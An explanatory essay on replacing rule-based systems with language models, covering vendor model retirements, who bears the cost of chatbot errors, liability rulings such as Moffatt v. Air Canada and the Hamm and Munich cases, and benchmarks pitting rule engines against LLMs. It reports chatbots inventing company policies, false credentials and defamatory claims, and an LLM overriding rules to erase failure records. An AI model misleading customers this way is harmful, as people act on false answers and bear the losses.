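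The claim that removing Q&A reduces confusion looks weak so far. *Mapa AI nástrojů kolem datové platformy* (Neoral, 2026), an architect's guide to Microsoft's AI tools for Czech readers, reports that clients keep asking where Copilot ends and the company's other AI tools begin. Over about two years, Microsoft renamed one of those tools from "AI skill" to "data agent" and renamed its AI development platform twice. Copilot in Power BI consists of four functions with different conditions, and a question may be billed to a different capacity from the one the customer expects. Removing Q&A takes away one overlapping tool, but Microsoft has been adding others faster.

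Microsoft's notice periods are mostly generous. LUIS customers had three and a half years, and CLU and Custom Question Answering customers have three. Power BI customers have had about 14 months, and Microsoft gave customers extra time on two of the four products. The information was not always clear. On 13 February 2026, a customer asked in *Clarification needed* (Mohammad, 2026) whether working chatbots were about to fail. A message in Language Studio, the website where customers edited their classifiers, gave its closing date as 16 February, three days away, while the documentation gave 20 March 2027. According to the documentation, existing chatbots would keep running either way.

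The notice is much shorter for the models that replace these tools. Microsoft normally retires a Foundry model 18 months after launch and refuses extensions. Customers can see that date from the start, but they can typically test the replacement only from about 90 days beforehand, and Microsoft promises a reminder at least 60 days ahead. For most deployment types, it can then switch customers to the new model automatically. If a customer turns this off, their service stops working on the retirement date.

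Until a model is retired, its weights stay fixed, which is better than having a supplier change the model without telling anyone. But an organisation that adopts each new model at launch still has to change models four times in six years, and check each time that the answers are still right. On 31 March 2026, the day LUIS closed, Microsoft also retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved customers on standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Those versions had come out in 2024, while LUIS customers had known about their deadline since 2022.

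## Who pays when the system is wrong

Some customers will act on an LLM's wrong answers, whether the organisation chose the LLM or its supplier imposed it. If customers bear most of the losses, the organisation has little financial reason to prevent them. This can explain the switch to LLMs even if managers know exactly how often the LLM is wrong.

### The borne-share rule

Let $B$ be the organisation's benefit from each contact the new system handles, $p$ the added probability of a harmful error compared with the old system, and $h$ the average harm from such an error. The borne share, $s$, is the fraction of that harm the organisation pays for. An organisation that considers only its own money adopts the system when

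$$B > s\,p\,h,$$

but society as a whole gains only when

$$B > p\,h.$$

If the benefit lies between the two amounts, adoption is profitable for the organisation and harmful overall.

Suppose a company's new system handles a million customer contacts a year and saves the company $3 on each. It misleads the customer in 2% of them, costing that customer $200 on average, and customers claim back one loss in twenty.

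| | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Company: $3 million saved, $200,000 repaid | +$2.8 million |
| Customers: $4 million lost, $200,000 recovered | −$3.8 million |
| Everyone together | −$1 million |

With these figures, the company profits at any error rate below 30%, but society loses at any rate above 1.5%. The company would give up the system only if it had to pay for more than three-quarters of the losses.

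The example leaves out any benefit to customers. If quicker answers were worth more than $1 per contact to them, the public would benefit overall despite the errors. The example also counts every loss as waste, but a customer who overpays because of a wrong answer may be overpaying the company. The public as a whole then loses less, and the company has even less reason to fix the error, because it keeps the money unless the customer claims it back.

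Bearing little of the loss from errors doesn't by itself give a company a reason to replace a rule-based system with an LLM. A company that ignores its customers' losses will choose whichever system is cheapest for it, and a script that already works is usually cheap to run. The LLM has to save money somewhere, perhaps by reducing calls to staff. If it does, its errors, which would otherwise be a strong objection, don't deter the company because customers bear most of the loss.

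### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada shows that a customer can make a company pay for its chatbot's mistake, but that doing so takes a lot of work. In November 2022 Moffatt booked flights because the airline's chatbot had wrongly said that passengers could claim the bereavement discount after travelling. An employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee said anything about claiming the discount later. When the airline refused the discount, Moffatt filed a small claim for C$880.

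Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". That interpretation is Rivers's, although people often quote it as the airline's own words. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not supply a copy.

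Moffatt had to prove five things to establish negligent misrepresentation:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- That reliance caused a loss.

Rivers found that the duty followed from the relationship between a business and its customer, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason for customers to check one part of a website against another.

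In February 2024 Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (Two sums in the ruling are each C$10 out, and by its own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.) The airline had earlier offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

To get this money, Moffatt kept a screenshot, exchanged emails with the airline for months and argued the case without a lawyer. The award came 15 months after the flights. Any passenger who got the same answer and gave up bore the whole loss. Since the damages covered only one customer's loss and included no penalty, a company in this position bears a share of the losses roughly equal to the fraction that customers pursue successfully. In the invented example, the company would pay the full $4 million only if each of its 1,000 successful claimants received $4,000 instead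 of $200.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, like many other accounts, presents the ruling against Air Canada as a decision about AI systems, although the airline's chatbot may have been scripted. The ruling is also a weak precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow law academics, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

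Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot, so the same reasoning would apply to a script and an LLM. But an LLM's error may be harder to prove, because the LLM may answer correctly the next day. A customer without a screenshot then depends on the company's records. If errors are harder to prove, switching to an LLM could reduce the share of the cost of errors that the company pays, as well as add errors.

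### Rulings on generative systems

Several courts have since dealt with systems that generated their answers. The closest parallel to Moffatt is a May 2026 decision by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany against Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments. In April 2025 someone asked its AI chatbot whether the managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and two other specialist titles the chatbot gave them don't exist.

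The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify and later published the judgment. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that the website texts behind it contained no such claim. The judges held that the company had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for its answers to customers, as the quick repair had shown. They relied on an earlier German ruling about rule-based software that assembled contracts from prewritten blocks of text, and saw no important legal difference between that software and the chatbot.

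Aesthetify had to pay €260 for the association's warning letter, plus interest and the costs of the case. It also risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it culpably repeats the claims. According to the law firm CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the decision was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the chatbot had replaced a scripted one.

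Two other German courts have ruled against companies that run generative systems for the public. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. An Overview had linked two related publishers to subscription scams, although none of the web pages it cited made that connection. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement and issued an injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 per breach. The publishers had not asked for damages, so all Google had to pay was 80% of the court costs and of the publishers' legal costs. Google told The Decoder that Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

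A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for the chatbot's false claim that a German association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). This summary is machine-written and gives no figure for damages. Neither Overviews nor Grok replaced a rule-based system that answered the same questions.

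A Chinese court reached the opposite result. In June 2025, a user called Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, it offered to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan and got nothing. Sixth Tone reports that the court reasoned that an AI has no legal status of its own. *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, a note by the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault, and that they are strict about illegal content but more lenient about accuracy. The cases also differ because Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own policy, while Liang's was describing a university that its provider didn't run.

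DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reported no known American decision like those in Hamm and British Columbia as of June 2026. A 2025 California law stops companies from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or who else was to blame.

Some American cases involve much larger sums. LTL LED is suing Google for more than $100 million over an AI-generated statement that it says was false and led customers to cancel contracts. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that a federal court returned the case to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused in July to dismiss the activist Robert Starbuck's defamation claim, but did not decide whether Google is liable. Starbuck had settled a similar dispute with Meta in August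 2025 and then advised the company on AI bias.

None of the companies that lost the cases in British Columbia, Hamm and Munich had to pay large damages. A large award against Google would make search companies reconsider the risk of using language models, but it would matter less to an insurer or airline whose chatbot's errors each cost a customer a few hundred dollars.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

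Organisations often warn users that an AI's answers may be wrong, as New York City did with its business chatbot. Such warnings helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case over a false answer from ChatGPT. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists several other reasons for the result. Only one person had received the answer, and that person already knew ChatGPT's limits and concluded that the answer was false before acting on it. Walters, the plaintiff, also could not show any damages that the law would compensate.

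The German judges were less receptive. Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The Hamm court replied that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. Google made a similar argument in Munich. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement by further research doesn't normally excuse whoever made it, and that Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcomed the Munich decision as the accountability people need.

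These results are compatible because the reader in the Georgia case had seen the warnings and was not deceived, while the German courts were considering ordinary readers who would believe the answer. A disclaimer is therefore weakest when a customer has relied on what a company's own chatbot said about the company, which is when the company most wants protection. The disclaimer may still save the company money. A customer who reads that answers "may contain errors" might decide that complaining is pointless, and the company then bears a smaller share of the cost of the error, even if a court would have ignored the warning.

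### Suppliers' contracts and insurance

A company that pays a misled customer may try to recover the money from the chatbot's supplier. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the company in the invented example pays its supplier $400,000 a year under a contract with that cap. If every misled customer claimed, the company would owe them $4 million and could recover at most $400,000 from the supplier.

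The supplier usually knows most about the model and can do most to improve it, but it bears only a tiny share of the losses when the model is wrong. It may even change the product without the buyer's knowledge, which the charity behind the chatbot Tessa says happened to it. Customers can generally hold the buyer responsible, whatever its contract with the supplier says. The Hamm court held Aesthetify responsible for its contractor's work, and DLA Piper warns companies not to expect that blaming a developer or vendor will protect them.

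Insurance can also weaken a company's incentive to prevent errors. If an insurer pays the claims and charges the same premium however often the chatbot errs, further errors cost the company nothing until the policy comes up for renewal. A premium that rises with the error rate would restore the incentive, but the insurer would first have to measure that rate.

Some insurers prefer not to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. In 2025, however, the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected.

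When an insurance policy excludes AI errors, the company has to pay successful claims itself. Exclusions therefore usually increase the company's share of the cost of those errors, although people sometimes cite them as a sign that companies are escaping it. The exception is a company that can't afford to pay, because its customers can't get the money from an insurer either. Exclusions make no difference to customers who never claim.

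### Product liability in the European Union

The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that the EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024. The revised Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, whether rule-based or AI. Liability is strict, so the injured person must show a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

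In *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Januschewsky, an Austrian communications professional who builds his own software, compares the new legal position of app makers to that of a kettle manufacturer. A manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software. People whose property is damaged no longer bear the first €500 of the loss themselves. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) adds that consumers can claim for lost data. National laws have to put these rules into effect, and Januschewsky notes that five days before the deadline Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament.

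Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude this liability towards an injured person, so the directive addresses one of the ways suppliers keep their share of the losses low. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses. Dangerous dieting advice could lead to a claim if it made somebody ill, but a wrong answer about a refund, a fare or a benefit could not. Most errors by customer-service chatbots presumably cause only financial losses, and people who suffer them still depend on national rules such as those the Hamm court applied.

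The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Product liability already covers exploding chargers, but it is harder for lawmakers to decide what to do about a customer who loses C$650 and is otherwise unhurt.

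### What makes companies careful

If it matters how much of an error's cost a company bears, companies should behave differently when they expect to pay. Aesthetify did, switching off its chatbot as soon as the warning letter arrived in April 2025, more than a year before the judgment. It then instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter that suppresses the German word for "specialist". The threat of legal action therefore led to a hybrid system, in which a fixed rule checks the LLM's output.

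However, Aesthetify kept the LLM, and the threat had not made it test the chatbot properly before launch. The judges thought it obvious that people considering cosmetic surgery would ask about the doctors' qualifications. Google's response is harder to interpret. A summary much like the first ones was still appearing eight days after the publishers complained. Google later displayed different text that distinguished one of the publishers from the dubious company, but it attributed the change to machine learning.

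Both companies were correcting particular answers. To learn whether liability affects the choice between a script and an LLM, researchers would need to compare companies before and after a change in what they must pay. The Hamm case may provide such a change. If the Federal Court of Justice overturned the decision and German companies then replaced their scripts with LLMs faster than companies elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the share of losses a company bears affects its choice.

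Defenders of companies can reply that even when nobody sues, companies have a reason to avoid misleading customers, because those customers may leave. In the invented example, if each customer is worth $500 in future profit, the $2.8 million gain disappears once 28% of misled customers leave. For a bank whose customers are worth $2,000 each, 7% is enough. The total cost to a company could exceed the customers' losses, in which case it would be more cautious than society needs.

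Bad publicity can do more damage than compensation. The C$812 award was trivial for an airline, but people still retell the story in articles about AI, which has probably harmed Air Canada more than the award did. In April 2025 an AI support bot at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, told a developer that each subscription now worked on only one device. The company had no such policy. Some subscribers announced that they were cancelling, and a co-founder apologised publicly within days. Cursor kept using AI to answer support emails but began labelling those replies as AI-generated. There is no sign that the bot had replaced a script.

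This discipline works best when customers notice the error, know who caused it and can switch to something better. Cursor's customers were programmers who compared their experiences online and could easily choose another tool. A policyholder who is wrongly told that a claim isn't covered may never discover the mistake. If rival insurers all use similar LLMs, switching won't help much. Newspapers also lose interest in chatbots that invent company policies once such errors become common.

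Sometimes the company that loses customers is not the one that runs the system. LTL LED says its customers believed what Google's AI had told them and cancelled their contracts with LTL, while Google lost nothing from the error until LTL sued.

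## Tests of rule engines against language models

Who bears the consequences of an LLM's errors matters only if the LLM makes more or worse errors than the software it replaces. Researchers have compared LLMs with rule-based systems on tax returns, legal rules, maintenance records and medical notes. These were laboratory tests, and none studied an organisation that had replaced a rule-based system or a product in daily use. But they show fairly clearly where rules are more accurate and where they are not.

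### Tax returns

Rule engines should do well on tax returns, because the law fixes the answer for any complete set of facts. LLMs did badly on them until recently. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models the facts for 51 fairly simple American returns, and the best got only 32% exactly right. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on TaxCalcBench returns for the 2025 tax year. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38% right working from the taxpayer's facts and the official instructions, and 66% when it could also search the web.

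*TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests nine recent models on 55 invented taxpayers. Claude Opus 5.5, from the AI company Anthropic, did best at completing whole returns. In 64.0% of them, it correctly filled in every field that an accountant had marked for checking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on the final outcome, at 81.8%, and got 91.9% of the marked fields right.

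The answer key comes from a rule system. Its 3,142 rules cover 63 tax issues, and each rule ties one field of a tax form to an official source. An accountant checked every rule. The researchers ran the rules on each taxpayer's facts to produce the correct return, and an accountant reviewed all 55 results. The rule system would score 100% by construction, so the benchmark measures how often models agree with its rules. If a rule misstates the law and the accountant missed the error, a model's correct answer is marked wrong.

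The models also had a harder task than the rule system, which had all the facts from the start. Each agent began with only some of them and had to get the rest from a simulated taxpayer, who answered only the specific question asked. An agent that never asked about a second job would get the return wrong even if its arithmetic was correct.

The stronger models' remaining errors were concentrated in a few issues. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. Gaps in knowledge of the rules probably caused some errors, since access to official guidance raised the share of perfect returns for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 7.3 percentage points. Even allowing for the benchmark's biases, a firm with a working tax engine has no good reason to use one of these models for the calculation instead.

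### Exceptions to exceptions

Many rules have exceptions, and some of those exceptions have exceptions of their own. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested LLMs on such rules using an invented law about spacecraft crews. Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, unless they are 60 or older. But the age exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt whatever their age or mission.

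Let $A$ mean that someone meets the ordinary requirement, $B$ that they are at least 60, $C$ that the mission is orbital, and $D$ that they have at least 1,000 hours. They pass if

$$A \lor (B \land \lnot C) \lor D,$$

which reads "A, or B without C, or D". None of the people in this table has a licence, so $A$ is false for all of them.

| Age and flight hours | Mission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 62, 600 hours | Suborbital | Passes because of age |
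| 62, 600 hours | Orbital | Fails, because the orbital mission cancels the age exemption |
| 62, 1,200 hours | Orbital | Passes because of experience |
| 59, 1,000 hours | Either | Passes because of experience |

The researchers' test included a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs, apparently because they treated the exemption for experience as if it depended on age. GPT-5.4 gave the right answer every time. A rule engine can't make this mistake once somebody has written the formula correctly, because it checks each part separately.

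The full test had 225 scenarios, of which 99 concerned two requirements for British citizenship, 68 spacecraft crews and 58 construction insurance. The strongest models made no mistakes on the citizenship scenarios, whose rules offer alternative routes but no deep nesting. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 got all 68 spacecraft scenarios right, Sonnet 4.6 got 62 and Opus 4.6 got 61. GPT-5.4 got two of the 58 insurance scenarios wrong. Every error that month denied somebody something they were entitled to, so the errors affected the unusual applicants whom the exceptions are meant to protect.

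When the researchers told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently, its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. It wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but wrongly accepted 20 instead of none.

The engine got all 225 scenarios right, but this is weak evidence because its own rules defined the right answers. All three authors belong to Aethis, which develops the engine and stands to profit from it. Their comparison on LegalBench, a public collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, is fairer because other people wrote the questions and answers. It covered 949 cases from nine of the tasks. The engine ran as part of a hybrid system, in which Sonnet 4.6 extracted facts from each text and fixed rules drew the conclusion.

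| System | Share of the 949 cases right |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with fixed rules | 94.8% |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 92.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 62.7% |

GPT-5.4 scored low mostly because of the prompt. On one task it answered "yes" to almost everything, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 93% when the researchers removed the worked examples.

The hybrid's small lead over the other two models also depends on the choice of tasks. Simpson and colleagues picked three of the nine because they suited the engine, and on one of those the hybrid beat Sonnet 4.6 by 41 percentage points. On the six tasks they drew at random, its lead over Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. Fixed rules seem to help when a decision combines several conditions, but they add little when the only difficulty is interpreting one clause.

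Newer models still perform poorly on complicated rules. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 LLMs on 96 scenarios, each built around five rules that could include exceptions, conflicts and priorities. The best model scored about 54 out of 100 on a marking scheme that also judged its reasoning. The study did not test a rule engine, which would have needed someone to encode the rules and facts before it could attempt the questions.

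### Work orders and scanned accounts

Rules can also extract information from text if the text is fairly predictable. Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, compared rules with an LLM on maintenance records from an imaginary rice-processing plant. Technicians' notes are short and full of abbreviations, such as "brg chng" for a bearing change. Each system had to identify which part had failed, how and why it failed, and what the technician did.

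| What the system had to identify | LLM | Rules | Merged system |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the part failed (failure mode) | 55.4% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Which part failed | 87.2% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| What the technician did | 92.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| What the symptom was | 53.5% | 59.7% | 61.1% |
| Why the part failed | 46.9% | 62.3% | Not reported |

The LLM often followed labels too literally. Some records called a job "preventive" when a worn part had broken, and the LLM classified the failure as planned work. An early version of the merged system let the LLM override the rules, which removed 99 failures from the records. In the final version, the LLM could only fill gaps and flag disagreements for a person to review, which produced the small gains in the last column.

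Raj points out that the data favoured the rules. The same project produced both the artificial records and the rules' list of abbreviations and synonyms, so the records contained few terms that the list didn't cover. The LLM was gpt-oss-120b, an open model, run at a low reasoning setting. A stronger model on real records might well reverse the result for failure modes.

Counting a system's mistakes can also mislead, because some cost much more than others. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) therefore put a price on each mistake. They invented a set of Brazilian companies, generated a year of accounts for each, planted errors and asked each system to find them. They priced a missed error at the estimated penalty under Brazilian tax law, and a false alarm at R$250 of professional time.

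| Quality of scanned documents | Average loss with the best rules | Average loss with the best LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | R$108 | R$5,699 |
| Mildly degraded | R$1,858 | R$6,447 |
| Noisy | R$4,937 | R$5,986 |

The rules' advantage shrank as the scans got worse, because the software that turned images into text garbled the words. A later round with new companies tested two ways to combine rules with an LLM. In one, an LLM agent looked for errors the rules had missed. It found nine but also raised 123 false alarms. In the other, an LLM only transcribed each page and the rules did the whole audit. Transcription was cheaper than the agent for 54 of the 60 companies and cost the same for the other six.

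Theodoro and Theodoro also changed the wording of the planted errors after finalising the rules' keyword lists. The agent then beat the rules, but almost entirely because of a date format. The rules missed all 15 errors that involved a delivery stamp with the month written as a word, and the agent found all 15. The agent found only 20 of the 45 errors where the new wording had to be understood by its meaning. A programmer could add rules for the new wording, but only after noticing the problem.

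The authors, who work at Avenza Cloud, treat none of these results as confirmed. The accounts are artificial, and a planned check on the scoring failed in the later round.

### Where LLMs read better than rules

The case for LLMs is stronger when the input is free text. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a test with 1,664 questions about 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. A rule that searched the records for matching text answered 45.4% correctly, while Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small open model from Google, answered 92.7%. The rule was a weak baseline because it did not interpret context. But more elaborate rules would need to anticipate how doctors phrase things, and they would have a large gap of 47 percentage points to close.

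Other medical tests used better rules and found smaller gaps. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026) compares LLMs with hand-coded text patterns for extracting values from Portuguese heart-scan reports. It uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses values or extracts wrong ones. The patterns scored 0.776, and a medical LLM combined with patterns scored 0.877. Most LLMs beat the patterns, but results varied widely with the model and settings. A "constrained" version of the combination scored 0.524, and one set-up with another medical model scored zero.

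In *Automated Extraction of Fluoropyrimidine Treatment and Treatment-Related Toxicities from Clinical Notes* (2025), rules averaged an F1 of about 0.86 at extracting mentions of cancer drugs and their side effects from notes. The paper describes this as competitive, although an LLM given examples matched expert annotation. In *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights* (2025), a small LLM averaged 0.858 and a set of rules 0.843 at extracting information from three doctors' notes. The rules' scores varied less from doctor to doctor, but a single unfamiliar term could significantly affect them.

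Rules therefore seem to perform about as well as language models when the rule writers know the vocabulary in advance. These studies mostly used small models, so current models would probably do better, while the rules would improve only if somebody revised them.

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) contains the test closest to customer service. The task was to sort 200 questions from bank customers by the kind of request. An LLM classified all of them and got 98% right. Fixed rules, which an LLM had written beforehand from examples, classified 62.5% of the questions and got 97.6% of those right.

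| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 122 | 3 | 75 |
| LLM | 196 | 4 | 0 |

The LLM gave 74 more right answers and one more wrong one. That is a far better ratio than in the earlier worked example, where each extra wrong answer came with four extra right ones. Using the LLM would be worthwhile even with the earlier figures for benefits and a working phone line. The extra right answers would be worth $370 and the 75 people who now got a reply would save $750, while the extra wrong answer would cost $500.

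Kovács and colleagues built the tool that wrote the rules, and they report single runs. A company that had refined its script for years would presumably cover more than 62.5% of questions. The test also left out the off-list questions that real customers ask. Still, the result is good evidence that an LLM can be an upgrade, though to the part that sorts messages. A bank could use the LLM for that and keep its scripted replies.

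In a second test, on removing personal information from court decisions, the rules did best on dates, quantities and case numbers, and the LLM did better on people, places and organisations. An organisation could divide the work this way, but doing so may not save much money. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes a project that used rules for the regular parts of hospital notes and an LLM for the rest. This cost 14.5% less than using the LLM for everything.

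### What an average score hides

All of these scores are averages, and an average doesn't reveal whether a system treats identical cases alike. Suppose two LLMs each get 90% of benefit claims right. Model A is always right about the same 90% of claims and always wrong about the others. Model B has a 90% chance of being right about any claim. Two people with identical claims will always get the same decision from Model A. Model B will give them different decisions with probability

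$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%.$$

Suppose Model A always answers the same 90% of questions correctly, while Model B has an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly on each run. Researchers can tell them apart by repeating each question and counting only those a model gets right every time. Over eight runs, Model A would still score 90%, but Model B would score $0.9^8$, or 43%. Bock and colleagues ran each tax return four times and found that scores fell as they required more of the runs to be correct, so the models they tested behaved at least partly like Model B.

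A more accurate model can be less consistent. Simpson and colleagues ran each of the 43 English-language scenarios in their citizenship test three times. GPT-5-mini got 98% right by majority vote and was consistent on 91%. The smaller GPT-5-nano got only 49% right but was consistent on 93%.

Opus 4.6 failed seven scenarios about spacecraft crews. The researchers repeated each one ten times, and it gave the wrong answer all 70 times. An organisation can reduce Model B's errors by asking it each question several times and taking the majority answer, but this would not correct the answers to those seven scenarios, and it would multiply the cost of each decision.

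Even consistent errors are harder to trace in an LLM than in rule-based systems such as Robodebt and MiDAS. A reviewer who finds one wrong decision by an LLM has no rule to check and must guess which other cases are similar enough to have gone wrong.

### When a model changes but its name does not

In April 2026, Simpson and colleagues repeated their tests with what they describe as the same prompts and software. Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, up from 61. GPT-5.4 no longer missed any insurance scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 62 spacecraft scenarios to 60, though a change that small could be chance. The models' names had not changed, and nobody had announced new versions. The researchers could not repeat the tests of a fourth model, GPT-5.3, because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

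Opus 4.6 had been wrong 70 times out of 70 and was then right on at least six of the same seven scenarios, an improvement that chance can't plausibly explain. The providers may have changed the models or the way they ran them, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI confirmed this. The researchers' own software is another possible cause. It had earlier cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers, and they had to correct that model's reported score from 27% to 64%. They also withdrew a result for GPT-5.4 that they could not reproduce.

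If models do change in this way, the changes are a particular problem for organisations that have to justify their decisions to a regulator. Suppose an insurer tests a model in March, finds that it wrongly rejects one type of claim, and has staff check those claims. The regulator approves the system on that basis. If the model changes in April, the staff may be checking claims the model now gets right, while it makes new mistakes on claims that nobody checks. The March test would be out of date even if the model had improved. If a customer later complains about a decision from March, the insurer may be unable to reproduce it.

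Simpson and colleagues argue that this instability is structurally incompatible with the checks that laws such as the EU's AI Act require. That goes too far, because an organisation can ask the supplier for a version with fixed weights, or run a downloadable model on its own machines. It can also run the same test cases every day. If a change breaks 2% of cases, 68 randomly chosen cases have a 75% chance of including at least one broken case, and 200 have a 98% chance.

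A rule engine's answers can also change if someone edits a rule, but the organisation controls when that happens and can test the new rule before it affects any customer. With a hosted LLM, the organisation has to keep testing even when its own staff have changed nothing.

### Rules that an LLM writes and an engine runs

An organisation can also use an LLM to write rules and then let an engine apply them. The LLM's randomness can then affect what the rules contain, but not how they treat each customer. Han and colleagues did this for American tax forms in *Law And Order*:

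1. Software splits each form into cells, such as "total gifts to charity", and creates an empty function for each cell.
2. An LLM reads the official instructions and writes the code for each function.
3. The program calculates a set of practice returns, and the researchers' software compares every cell with the correct value.
4. The LLM rewrites any function that gave a wrong value, and the process repeats until all the cells match.
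5. The researchers freeze the program and test it on new returns, which accountants wrote separately.

The program GPT-6 wrote calculated 95% of the new returns correctly before repairs and 100% after them. When the same model calculated each return itself, it got at most 66% right. It could evidently write the tax rules as a program, but it could not apply them reliably to one taxpayer after another.

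The other models did worse. After the same repairs, Claude Opus 5.5's program got 85% right and Claude Fable 5.1's got 72.5%. Both did better with a simpler method, in which the model revised its program after seeing the results of running it. The paper describes 51 test returns, but its percentages fit 50 returns for the models working alone and 40 for the programs, so the two sets of scores may not cover the same returns. Even a program that got all 51 returns right could have a true error rate of nearly 6%.

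Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, also found that translating tax rules into logic programs could greatly improve accuracy. Based on real penalties for tax errors, they estimated that the cost of using such a system would be well below real-world averages.

This changes the choice between rules and LLMs, because the best argument against rule engines has been the cost of keeping them up to date. According to Han and colleagues, the US government's Direct File tax software took $16 million and more than two years to build. If an LLM can draft new rules in hours and accountants only have to test them, an organisation has much less reason to let an LLM make the decisions.

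Correcting the rules may become easier too. In the court-decision test, one rule in *RuleChef* wrongly labelled case numbers such as "1432/03" as quantities. Kovács and colleagues wrote one sentence of feedback on each of three faulty rules, and an LLM rewrote the rules in 92 seconds. The F1 score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100. But the score for a category not mentioned in the feedback fell by 2.7 points, so someone still has to retest all the rules after a correction.

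The engine still applies whatever rules the LLM wrote, including any based on a misreading of the law. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this about their own product, which also uses LLMs to draft rules. They rely on test cases from experts to catch such mistakes, but the tests cover only the situations the experts thought to include.

The process also has to require the use of the engine rather than leave that choice to the LLM. In the first round of the Brazilian audit study, LLM agents could call a rule engine at any time. In about 40% of runs, they still used up their 60 permitted actions without reporting a single error, even though a set-up mistake had left hints about the planted errors in a file they could read.

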